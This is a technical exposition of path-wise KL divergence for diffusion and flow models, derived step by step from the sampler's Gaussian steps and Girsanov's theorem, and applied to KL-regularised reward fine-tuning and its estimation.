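# Path-wise KL divergence between diffusion models and its use in alignment

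## Diffusion sampling, reward fine-tuning and KL divergence

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, video, molecular structures or other data by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Developers usually first train an image model on a very large collection of examples so that it learns what images look like. They then adjust it towards some measure of what people want from an image. This second stage, called alignment or fine-tuning, can undo part of what the first achieved, so many methods add a penalty that grows as the fine-tuned model moves away from the original. One widely used penalty is the path-wise Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Because of how diffusion models sample, it compares the two models over the whole sequence of denoising steps, even though users care about the finished image.

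### Noising and the score

Training begins with a process that destroys data. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, take a clean sample $x_0$ and mix in a little Gaussian noise at each of $T$ steps, following a fixed decreasing sequence of numbers $\alpha_t$ that starts at $\alpha_0 = 1$ and ends near zero. Sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, so all the steps up to $t$ collapse into one:

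$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

At $\alpha_t = 0.5$, the image and the noise have equal weight. By step $T$, almost nothing of the image remains, so $x_T$ looks like Gaussian noise whatever the image was.

Generation runs this process backwards, which requires the score, the gradient of the log density of noised data at a given noise level. The score is $s(x,t) = \nabla_x \log \pi_t(x)$, where $\pi_t$ is the density of $x_t$ over all training images and all draws of noise. It is a vector of the same size as the image and points in the direction in which the density increases fastest. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the score at $x$ is $(m-x)/v$, which points towards the mean and grows in magnitude with distance from it.

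Many networks output a guess at the noise instead. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and the $\epsilon$ that went in. The best possible guess is the average of all the noises that could have produced this $x_t$, and that average contains the score. To see why, fix one image $x_0$. Then $x_t$ is Gaussian around $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0$, with score $-(x_t - \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0)/(1-\alpha_t)$, which equals $-\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. Averaging over every image that could lie behind $x_t$ gives the identity that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as the simplest calculation behind noise prediction:

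$$\mathbb E[\epsilon \mid x_t = x] = -\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;s(x,t).$$

The intuition in *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) is that noise corrupts a natural image, so moving in the opposite direction raises the log probability the most.

Many newer systems use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity. There the usual path is a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ running continuously from 0 to 1, and the velocity $v$ is the average of $\epsilon - x_0$ given $x_t$. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, derive a general conversion between velocity and score, which on this path reduces to

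$$s(x,t) = -\frac{x + (1-t)\,v(x,t)}{t}.$$

The term in $x$ drops out when one compares two models at the same point. If their velocities differ by $\delta$, their scores differ by $-\delta\,(1-t)/t$. The squared score difference is therefore the squared velocity difference times $(1-t)^2/t^2$, a factor that depends only on the noise level. This factor is 81 at $t = 0.1$ and about 0.012 at $t = 0.9$, so a penalty that weights all noise levels equally in velocity weights them very unequally in score.

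### Sampling, with and without fresh noise

The sampler draws $x_T$ from a standard Gaussian and works down to $x_0$. At each step it uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean image, then moves that estimate back to a slightly lower noise level than before, partly with the predicted noise and partly with fresh noise. Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, write the step in terms of the score:

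$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,x_t + b_t\,s(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal N(0,I).$$

Substituting the noise identity into the update of Song and colleagues gives the coefficients

$$a_t = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}, \qquad b_t = a_t(1-\alpha_t) - \sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)(1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2)}.$$

The network computes only the score $s$, and the developer fixes the score coefficient $b_t$ and the step noise $\sigma_t$ in advance. Given $x_t$, the next state is therefore Gaussian with mean $a_t x_t + b_t s(x_t,t)$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ in every coordinate. The derivations below use this fact repeatedly.

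The step noise is a free choice. One particular value,

$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\alpha_t}}\sqrt{1-\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}},$$

recovers the original sampler for these models (DDPM, for denoising diffusion probabilistic model), which treats generation as the noising process reversed in time. Let $\eta$ stand for the sampler's noise relative to that value. At $\eta = 1$ the sampler is the ordinary stochastic one. At $\eta = 0$ it adds no fresh noise at all, so chance enters only through $x_T$, and the same starting noise always yields the same image.

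Changing $\sigma_t$ also changes $b_t$. In a step from $\alpha_t = 0.5$ to $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.6$, the stochastic sampler has $\sigma_t \approx 0.365$ and $b_t \approx 0.183$, while the deterministic one has $b_t \approx 0.101$. Fresh noise spreads the samples out, and the stronger push along the score pulls them back together. Lai and colleagues prove that these two effects cancel in continuous time with the exact score, so the distribution of $x_t$ at each $t$ is the same for any amount of fresh noise. Real samplers only approximate these conditions because the network has errors and the number of steps is finite. Being able to choose $\sigma_t$ is still useful in practice. Song and colleagues reused a trained network with the deterministic sampler, skipped most of the steps, and obtained high-quality images 10 to 50 times faster than with DDPM. The cancellation also means that two samplers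 can produce the same distribution of finished images through different paths.

### KL divergence

For two probability densities $p$ and $q$, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb E_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p(x)/q(x))$ over samples $x$ from $p$. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and it depends on the order of the arguments. Throughout, $p$ is the fine-tuned model and $q$ is the reference model, the frozen pretrained model from which we measure drift. The reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, averages over samples from the fine-tuned model, while the forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages over samples from the reference.

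The direction of the KL divergence matters a good deal when a model loses variety. Suppose the reference $q$ produces cats half the time and dogs half the time, and $p$ produces the same cats but no dogs. Every sample from $p$ is twice as probable under $p$ as under $q$, so the reverse KL is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The forward KL is infinite, because half of the samples from $q$ have probability zero under $p$. Lai and colleagues call the forward direction mode covering, because a model that minimises it must put some probability wherever the reference does. The reverse KL becomes infinite when $p$ produces things that $q$ never would. Khalafi and colleagues found the same contrast when combining several pretrained models, where reverse-KL constraints lead to samples from the intersection of the models and forward-KL constraints lead to samples from their union.

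Most fine-tuning methods penalise the reverse KL, which is convenient because it can be estimated from the samples already generated to collect rewards during training. But the example also shows a weakness of the reverse KL, which is only 0.69 when a model drops half of what it used to produce and about 2.3 when it drops nine tenths.

For two Gaussians with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, the divergence has a short formula. The log ratio of the densities at $x$ is $(\|x-\mu_q\|^2 - \|x-\mu_p\|^2)/2\sigma^2$. Averaged over $x$ from the first Gaussian, the two squared distances share the same contribution from the variance, which cancels, and what remains is

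$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_p,\sigma^2 I)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\mu_q,\sigma^2 I)\big) = \frac{\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

When two Gaussians have the same variance, the KL divergence between them is the same in either order. With means 0.3 apart and $\sigma = 0.5$, it is $0.3^2/(2 \times 0.5^2) = 0.18$. With the same means and $\sigma = 0.1$, it is 4.5. Narrower Gaussians overlap less, so the same shift produces a larger divergence, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ goes to zero. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) uses the equal-variance formula to turn the KL penalty on each denoising step into a squared distance between predicted means.

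### Reward fine-tuning and over-optimisation

Reward fine-tuning starts from a copy of the reference model and changes its weights so that its samples get a higher reward $r(x_0)$. In text-to-image work the reward usually depends on the prompt too, and everything below then holds for each prompt separately. The reward may be a neural network that predicts human preferences, such as PickScore, which was trained on pairs of images in which a person had chosen one over the other. It may also be a program that checks a single property, such as whether the words requested in the prompt are legible in the image.

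Maximising only the average reward causes problems even if the reward is perfect, because a model can reach the maximum by producing its single best image every time. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that, in practice, aggressive optimisation often leads to mode collapse, where the samples become near-copies of one another, and to drift away from the pretrained distribution.

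A second problem is that real rewards are imperfect. A learned reward is fitted to images that people rated, and it extrapolates on unfamiliar ones. Its score can be treated as true quality plus an error. Training to increase the score therefore favours images with large positive errors, and once the easy gains in quality are gone, the error can account for most of the further increase. A reward for legible text has a simpler flaw, which is that it doesn't measure composition or realism, so training can worsen both. The result is reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality or diversity it was meant to represent falls.

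Keeping the model near the reference addresses both problems, at least partly. *PRDP* (2024), which presents a method for large-scale reward fine-tuning, argues that a KL penalty preserves the pretrained model's general abilities and keeps the generated images in the region where the reward model is accurate. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the set of rated samples is typically much smaller than the pretraining set, and that the model can overfit to it without the penalty.

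### The reward-weighted distribution

The standard objective subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the expected reward. Let $p_0$ and $q_0$ be the distributions of finished samples from the fine-tuned and reference models. The divergence between them is the endpoint KL, and the objective is

$$J(p) = \mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_0}[r(x_0)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,q_0),$$

where the penalty weight $\beta > 0$ sets the price of drift. The best possible $p_0$ has a closed form. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) obtains it with Lagrange multipliers, but *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) has a shorter route, given there for $\beta = 1$. Written for any $\beta$, it begins by moving the reward inside the logarithm:

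$$J(p) = -\beta\,\mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_0}\left[\log\frac{p_0(x_0)}{q_0(x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is positive but does not integrate to one. Dividing by its integral $Z = \mathbb E_{x_0\sim q_0}[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}]$, which we assume finite, makes it a proper density,

$$p^*(x_0) = \frac{1}{Z}\,q_0(x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p^*).$$

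The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $p_0 = p^*$. So the optimum is the reward-weighted distribution $p^*$, which is the reference distribution multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and renormalised.

Suppose the reference produces two images equally often, with rewards 1 and 0. The optimal model produces the better image 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.25$. As $\beta$ grows, the optimal model approaches the reference. At any $\beta$, two images with equal reward keep the relative frequency they had under the reference. A model that has collapsed onto one of several equally rewarded images is therefore not at the optimum of this objective, and the collapse comes from the training or from whatever penalty the method used in place of the endpoint KL.

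The formula also shows the limits of the protection against a faulty reward. If the reference produces one image a million times less often than another, the rarer image becomes the more frequent one under $p^*$ once its reward is higher by more than $\beta\log 10^6$, or about $13.8\,\beta$. An error in the reward can create that difference by itself, so the choice of $\beta$ depends on how wrong the reward can be, which developers seldom know. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) describe the usual remedy as trial and error, which means fine-tuning at several strengths and keeping the best model. For their own comparisons, they fine-tuned the image model SDXL at six values of $\beta$ between 500 and 10,000. These values do not carry over to other methods, because they depend on the scale of the reward and on how the method computes its penalty.

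### The missing density

The expected reward is easy to estimate: generate samples, score them, take the average. The endpoint KL also needs $\log p_0(x_0)$ and $\log q_0(x_0)$ for each sample, and a diffusion model does not supply these cheaply. Many different trajectories can end in the same image, and the probability of the image is a sum over all of them:

$$p_0(x_0) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T.$$

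Every intermediate state has as many dimensions as the image, so even for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 1,000 steps, the integral runs over about three million dimensions. A deterministic sampler avoids the integral because each image comes from a single starting noise sample. However, computing the image's density still requires tracking how volume expands or contracts along the whole trajectory, which takes a lot of computation to repeat for every sample in training.

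Manujith and colleagues ran into this obstacle when they tried to avoid the repeated fine-tuning. The formula for $p^*$ implies that the optimum at strength $\beta/\lambda$ is proportional to $q_0^{1-\lambda}(p^*)^{\lambda}$, so mixing one tuned model with the original should yield all the others. They could not evaluate this mixture for finished samples, so they mixed the two models' Gaussians at every denoising step, which for equal variances amounts to a weighted average of the means. Across 15 comparisons with models fine-tuned at the target strength, the average PickScore differed by a mean of about 0.00036. The scores themselves had a mean of 0.2305 and a standard deviation of 0.0014. That is close, though two models can have the same average score with different distributions of images.

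Fine-tuning methods make similar substitutions. Passaro and colleagues divide them into those that replace the missing log-probability with the probabilities of the individual sampling steps, and those that replace it with the denoising loss on a finished sample. Using the individual steps is natural when the sampler is stochastic, because each step is drawn from a Gaussian whose mean and variance the sampler has already computed. The probability of a complete trajectory is therefore a product of known terms, and the path-wise KL compares two models using these trajectory probabilities.

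## The definition over whole trajectories and the score-difference formula

A trajectory is the full list of states that the sampler visits, $x_{0:T} = (x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T)$, from the starting noise $x_T$ to the finished sample $x_0$. The path-wise KL is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over such lists:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{0:T}\,\|\,q_{0:T}) = \mathbb E_{x_{0:T}\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{0:T})}\right].$$

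Some papers call path-wise KL "trajectory KL" or "path-space KL". To estimate it, one generates many samples with the fine-tuned model, keeping every intermediate state. For each sample, one subtracts the log-probability of the whole sequence under the reference model from its log-probability under the fine-tuned model, then averages the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At a divergence of 1 nat, trajectories from the fine-tuned model are about 2.7 times as probable under that model as under the reference, in geometric mean.

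### From one joint distribution to a sum over steps

Each state in the sampler depends only on the state before it, so the probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting noise times the probability of every step:

$$p(x_{0:T}) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t), \qquad q(x_{0:T}) = q(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t).$$

The logarithm of the ratio is then a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{0:T})} = \log\frac{p(x_T)}{q(x_T)} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}.$$

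Both samplers draw $x_T$ from the same standard Gaussian, so the first term is zero on every trajectory.

What remains is to average the other terms over trajectories from $p$. For a single $t$, we can take this average in two stages, first over $x_{t-1}$ with $x_t$ held fixed and then over $x_t$. The inner average is the expected log ratio of two step distributions under the first of them, which is exactly a KL divergence. Hence

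$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{0:T}\,\|\,q_{0:T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{x_t\sim p_t}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of the state that the fine-tuned sampler reaches at step $t$. This is the chain rule for KL divergence. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, go through the same lines for robot controllers that generate each action by denoising, so nothing in the argument is particular to images. It does not use the Gaussian form of the steps either.

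The Gaussian form comes in last. Given $x_t$, both models draw $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_t^2$ and mean $a_t x_t + b_t s(x_t,t)$. The part $a_t x_t$ is common to both, so the means differ by $b_t(s_p - s_q)$, and the equal-variance formula gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{0:T}\,\|\,q_{0:T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{x_t\sim p_t}\left[\frac{b_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\,\big\|s_p(x_t,t)-s_q(x_t,t)\big\|^2\right].$$

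Multiplying the difference in scores by the coefficient $b_t$ gives the distance between the two predicted next states. Dividing by $\sigma_t$ expresses that distance in units of the noise added at that step, which is the right scale because more noise makes the two models harder to tell apart. The formula uses only outputs that the two networks already compute, so it doesn't require the density of a finished image.

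### When the formula holds

The derivation assumed that both samplers use the same noise schedule and the same step noise. Khalafi and colleagues point out that the divergence stays tractable when the schedules differ, and the general Gaussian formula shows what changes. If the step noises are $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_q$, and the state has $d$ coordinates, each step has the additional term

$$\frac d2\left(\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_q^2}-1-\log\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_q^2}\right),$$

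while $\sigma_q$ replaces $\sigma_t$ in the term for the means. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. If $\sigma_p$ is 1% larger than $\sigma_q$, the additional term is about 0.31 nats at every step, or 306 nats over 1,000 steps, even if the two networks are identical. A penalty on the network's behaviour therefore needs matched samplers.

The divergence between the two models' starting distributions drops out of the sum because fine-tuning leaves the distribution of $x_T$ unchanged.

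The step noise must also be positive, since the divergence between two Gaussians with different means becomes infinite at $\sigma_t = 0$. This affects ordinary stochastic samplers too, because the DDPM step noise given earlier contains the factor $1-\alpha_{t-1}$, which is zero at the last step, where $\alpha_0 = 1$. Gao and colleagues have the same factor in the denominator of their per-step weight, so the last term of their sum, taken literally, is undefined. An implementation can add a little noise at the last step or measure the divergence only down to $x_1$, which leaves the final step without a penalty.

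Finally, the states $x_t$ must come from the fine-tuned model's own sampling runs. Adding noise to finished images produces states with the right noise level, but they generally don't follow the distribution $p_t$.

### In terms of predicted noise

For networks that output a noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$, substituting $s = -\hat\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{0:T}\,\|\,q_{0:T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{x_t\sim p_t}\left[\frac{b_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2(1-\alpha_t)}\,\big\|\hat\epsilon_p(x_t,t)-\hat\epsilon_q(x_t,t)\big\|^2\right].$$

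For the DDPM step noise the weight simplifies. Write $\mathrm{SNR}_t = \alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t)$ for the signal-to-noise ratio. Substituting the expressions for $b_t$ and $\sigma_t$ and cancelling leaves

$$\frac{b_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2(1-\alpha_t)} = \frac12\left(\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{t-1}}{\mathrm{SNR}_t}-1\right).$$

The weight is half the step's relative increase in signal-to-noise ratio, so a step that raises the ratio by 4% has weight 0.02. The final step raises the ratio to infinity, so its weight is infinite, which is the problem with that step noted earlier. An unweighted average of squared noise differences, the form of the usual training loss, is therefore a different quantity from the path-wise KL unless every step raises the ratio by the same percentage.

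### A factor missing from a printed version

Lemma 1 in the main text of Khalafi and colleagues gives the weight as $1/(2\sigma_t^2)$, omitting the factor $b_t^2$. Their proof in Appendix C.1 includes it, giving $\beta_t^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$, where $\beta_t$ is their symbol for the score coefficient and is unrelated to the penalty weight $\beta$. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* provides an independent check for the DDPM sampler. Let $r_t = \alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1}$ be the single-step coefficient, where $\alpha_t$ is cumulative. The score coefficient is then $b_t = (1-r_t)/\sqrt{r_t}$, and the paper's per-step divergence has the weight $(1-r_t)^2/(2r_t\sigma_t^2)$, which equals $b_t^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$.

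Checking the units also shows, without any derivation, that something is missing from the printed expression. A KL divergence does not depend on the units of the data, but rescaling pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0 to 255 divides the score by 255 and multiplies $\sigma_t$ by 255, so the printed expression shrinks by a factor of $255^4$. The coefficient $b_t$ grows by a factor of $255^2$, and including it keeps the value the same.

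The size of the discrepancy is clear from one step. Take a DDPM step with $r_t = 0.98$ and cumulative $\alpha_t = 0.5$, use the common choice $\sigma_t^2 = 1-r_t = 0.02$, and let the squared difference between the noise predictions be 4. The squared score difference is $4/(1-0.5) = 8$, and $b_t = 0.02/\sqrt{0.98} \approx 0.0202$. The correct term is

$$\frac{0.0202^2}{2\times 0.02}\times 8 \approx 0.08 \text{ nats},$$

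while the printed weight gives $8/0.04 = 200$.

The penalty weight $\beta$ could absorb a constant error, but this one varies along the schedule with $b_t$. Suppose $1-r_t$ rises from 0.0001 near the clean image to 0.02 near pure noise, again with $\sigma_t^2 = 1-r_t$. The correct weight on the squared score difference then rises from 0.00005 to about 0.01, while the printed weight falls from 5,000 to 25. Implementing the lemma as printed would therefore penalise score changes most at low noise levels, where the true divergence weights them least. The error does not affect the paper's duality theorem for alignment, which relies only on the KL divergence being convex in the distribution over trajectories.

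### Continuous time and Girsanov's theorem

Developers often change the number of sampling steps, so it helps to know what happens to the sum as the steps become finer. In *Score as Action*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on one prompt with 50 steps, using DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method that fixes the steps in advance. The average reward rose by 0.046 when they sampled with 50 steps and by less than 0.016 with 100. The result comes from one prompt and a short training run, but it suggests that part of the gain was specific to the step size.

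Let $u$ be the noise level in continuous time, from 1 at pure noise down to 0 at the clean sample, and divide this interval into $T$ steps of length $\Delta = 1/T$. Let $g(u)^2$ be the rate at which the noising process adds variance, so that $1-r_t \approx g^2\Delta$. For small $\Delta$, the sampling step at noise level $\eta$ is approximately

$$x_{u-\Delta} = x_u + \left[\tfrac12 g^2 x_u + \tfrac{1+\eta^2}{2}\,g^2\,s(x_u,u)\right]\Delta + \eta\,g\sqrt{\Delta}\;z.$$

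The bracketed term is the drift, the direction in which the state moves on average, and the last term is the random kick. As $\Delta$ goes to zero, the path becomes continuous and the kicks become a Brownian motion.

A continuous path has no finite list of steps whose probabilities we can multiply, so we use Girsanov's theorem to define the ratio of two path probabilities. An observer who sees only the path cannot tell which part of each movement came from the drift and which from the noise. Someone who assumes the wrong drift can therefore still explain the path by attributing the discrepancy to noise. This inferred noise is no longer centred on zero, and its lower probability measures how badly the assumed drift fits. The theorem turns this comparison into an exact density ratio for the whole path, provided that both processes have the same amount of noise.

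The discrete sampler already shows how this works. On a trajectory from the fine-tuned model, the step is $x_{t-1} = \mu_p + \sigma_t z_t$, where $\mu_p$ is that model's predicted mean. To produce the same $x_{t-1}$, the reference would have needed the noise $z_t + h_t$, with

$$h_t = \frac{b_t}{\sigma_t}\big(s_p(x_t,t)-s_q(x_t,t)\big).$$

The log ratio of the Gaussian density at $z_t$ to that at $z_t + h_t$ is $(\|z_t+h_t\|^2-\|z_t\|^2)/2$, so over the whole trajectory

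$$\log\frac{p(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{0:T})} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(h_t\cdot z_t + \tfrac12\|h_t\|^2\right).$$

The noise $z_t$ is independent of $x_t$, so the terms $h_t\cdot z_t$ average to zero. The remaining terms average to the score-difference formula.

Now insert the continuous-time coefficients, $b_t \approx \frac{1+\eta^2}{2}g^2\Delta$ and $\sigma_t \approx \eta g\sqrt\Delta$. Then $h_t \approx k(u)\sqrt\Delta$ with

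$$k(u) = \frac{1+\eta^2}{2\eta}\,g(u)\,\big(s_p(x_u,u)-s_q(x_u,u)\big).$$

As the steps shrink, the sum of $h_t\cdot z_t$ tends to an integral of $k$ against the Brownian motion $W$ that drives the fine-tuned sampler, and the sum of $\frac12\|h_t\|^2$ tends to an ordinary integral. The result is Girsanov's formula. With $P$ and $Q$ for the two distributions over continuous paths,

$$\log\frac{dP}{dQ} = \int k\cdot dW + \frac12\int\|k\|^2\,du.$$

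The first integral again has mean zero, which leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac12\left(\frac{1+\eta^2}{2\eta}\right)^2\int_0^1 g(u)^2\;\mathbb E_{x_u\sim p_u}\big\|s_p(x_u,u)-s_q(x_u,u)\big\|^2\,du.$$

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scores as Actions*, derive this for any positive $\eta$. Their statement of Girsanov's theorem requires that the integral of $\|k\|^2$ have a finite average and that the density ratio average to one over paths from the reference, as a proper density ratio does. *The Loss Floor of Denoising Score Matching* (2026) derives the same integrand from a single short step. For two processes with drifts $v_1$ and $v_2$ and the same noise variance $\gamma$ per unit of time, the divergence over an interval $\Delta t$ is $\frac{\Delta t}{2\gamma}\|v_1-v_2\|^2$ to leading order.

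At $\eta = 1$ the weight is simply $g^2/2$, and for this case Gao and colleagues show that the discrete sum tends to the integral. Their discrete weight is, in the notation used here,

$$\frac{1-r_t}{2r_t}\cdot\frac{1-\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_{t-1}}.$$

As the steps get finer, $r_t$ and the second fraction both tend to one at any fixed noise level, leaving $(1-r_t)/2$, or $g^2\Delta/2$. The argument fails only at the last step, where the second fraction is infinite, so the limit requires one of the remedies described above.

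The factor in front of the integral depends on how much fresh noise the sampler adds. It is 1 at $\eta = 1$, about 1.6 at $\eta = 0.5$ and about 25 at $\eta = 0.1$, and it grows without limit as $\eta$ goes to zero. For a deterministic sampler, Zhao and colleagues call the resulting bound vacuous and use a separate argument. The integral is the divergence between paths, which in general is only an upper bound on the KL between finished samples, as *Understanding Diffusion Models by Feynman's Path Integral* (2024) notes. Both of Zhao and colleagues' papers present it as the divergence between finished samples, although the proof in their 2024 paper ends with an inequality.

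In a simple example, the correct sum does not depend on the number of steps. Suppose the reference model generates a standard one-dimensional Gaussian and the fine-tuned model generates the same Gaussian shifted by 1. The noised data then has variance 1 in both cases, the exact scores are $-x$ and $-(x-\sqrt{\alpha_t})$, and their squared difference is $\alpha_t$ for every $x$. With $\sigma_t^2 = 1-r_t$, each term of the sum equals $\frac12(\alpha_{t-1}-\alpha_t)$, so the terms telescope to $\frac12(1-\alpha_T)$. If $\alpha_T = 0.01$, the path-wise KL is 0.495 nats with either 100 or 1,000 steps. With a constant $r_t$, the weight printed in the lemma instead gives about 233 with 100 steps and about 23,300 with 1,000, and the result grows without bound as the number of steps increases.

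### Estimating the divergence from samples

In practice, the expectation is estimated with a Monte Carlo average over sampled trajectories. One runs the fine-tuned sampler, evaluates the reference network on every state it visits, and adds up the weighted squared differences between the two networks' outputs. Sampling already produces the fine-tuned network's outputs, so the extra computation is one reference evaluation per step. For 64 trajectories of 50 steps, that is 3,200 evaluations, which roughly doubles the computation needed to generate the samples. The reference network also takes up memory, but not always as a second full copy. Khalafi and colleagues fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small additions to frozen weights, and switching off the additions gives back the original network.

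Picking one step at random for each trajectory and multiplying its term by $T$ reduces the computation to 64 evaluations in the example. The estimate is still correct on average, but it is noisier, especially when a few steps contribute most of the total.

Another estimator uses the log ratio of the trajectory directly and so keeps the terms $h_t\cdot z_t$. Its average is the same, but those terms add only noise. If the $h_t$ vary little between trajectories, the variance of a single estimate is $\sum_t\|h_t\|^2$, twice the divergence. At a divergence of 0.5 nats, the standard deviation is then 1 and many estimates are negative, whereas the squared differences never are. Gao and colleagues observed a related effect in an ablation with plain Gaussian controllers, where an analytically computed KL worked better than a sampled one.

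The gradient is harder to compute correctly than the value, because changing the fine-tuned network changes both the squared differences at the visited states and which states the sampler visits. Differentiating the sum with the states held fixed captures only the first effect. Differentiating through the entire sampling run captures both, but requires keeping the intermediate computations of every step in memory. Gao and colleagues reject this because it is resource-intensive and because the randomness of the path makes the gradient noisy. Instead, they train a second network to predict, from a partly denoised action, the final value minus all the penalties still to come. Each denoising step can then be trained on its own, by weighing its own penalty against the predicted value of the state it leads to. In their runtime comparison on a simulated walking robot, the controller's training time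 did not grow with the number of denoising steps, while it rose steeply for a method that differentiates through the whole path. The drawback is that the penalty now acts through a learned prediction, which can be wrong.

Stored trajectories also go out of date when the model is updated, because their states come from the earlier version and averaging over them no longer gives an average over $p_t$. Reweighting each old trajectory by its probability ratio corrects this in principle. But when the $h_t$ are nearly constant across trajectories, the useful fraction of the sample is about $e^{-2D}$, where $D$ is the path-wise KL between the new model and the old one. When $D$ is 5 nats, that is about one trajectory in 22,000, so reweighting works only across small updates.

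### Averaging over the reference model instead

Equal-variance Gaussians have the same divergence in either order, so swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the per-step terms as they were. Only the distribution of the states changes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{0:T}\,\|\,p_{0:T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{x_t\sim q_t}\left[\frac{b_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\,\big\|s_p(x_t,t)-s_q(x_t,t)\big\|^2\right].$$

Code that computes the squared differences on trajectories from the reference is therefore estimating the forward KL, whatever its documentation calls it.

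The forward version is easier to optimise. The reference is frozen, so one can generate its trajectories and outputs once and reuse them throughout training. The states do not depend on the weights being trained, so differentiating with the states held fixed gives the correct gradient, and the penalty becomes an ordinary regression towards the reference's outputs. Theoretical work on how accurately diffusion models sample also tends to use this direction. *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization* (2023) bounds the divergence from the true reversed process to the learned one by the score error averaged over the true process. The score training loss is an average over noised data, which has the same distribution as the true process, so the training loss controls the bound.

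For fine-tuning, the drawback of the forward KL is that it gives little weight to changes in regions the reference model rarely visits. Suppose that at some step the two scores differ only in one region of image space, and by the same amount throughout it. If the fine-tuned model enters that region on half of its trajectories and the reference on one in a thousand, the reverse KL term for this step is 500 times the forward one. Reward training tends to push the model into such regions, which is a good reason to use the reverse KL despite the extra computation needed to sample from the fine-tuned model.

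### Masked diffusion and jump rates

Text consists of separate tokens, so there is no gradient with respect to the data and no score in the sense used so far. In masked diffusion, the noising process replaces tokens by a mask symbol until the whole text is masked, and the sampler starts from a fully masked text and fills in the positions. Its state does not drift but stays the same for a while and then jumps. In continuous time a network determines the jump rates $R_p(x,y)$, defined so that a sampler in state $x$ jumps to state $y$ within a short interval $\Delta$ with probability $R_p(x,y)\,\Delta$. The rates may depend on the time $u$, which the notation leaves out. For two such samplers with the same start, the path-wise KL is

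$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \int_0^1\mathbb E_{x\sim p_u}\left[\sum_{y\neq x}\left(R_p(x,y)\log\frac{R_p(x,y)}{R_q(x,y)} - R_p(x,y) + R_q(x,y)\right)\right]du.$$

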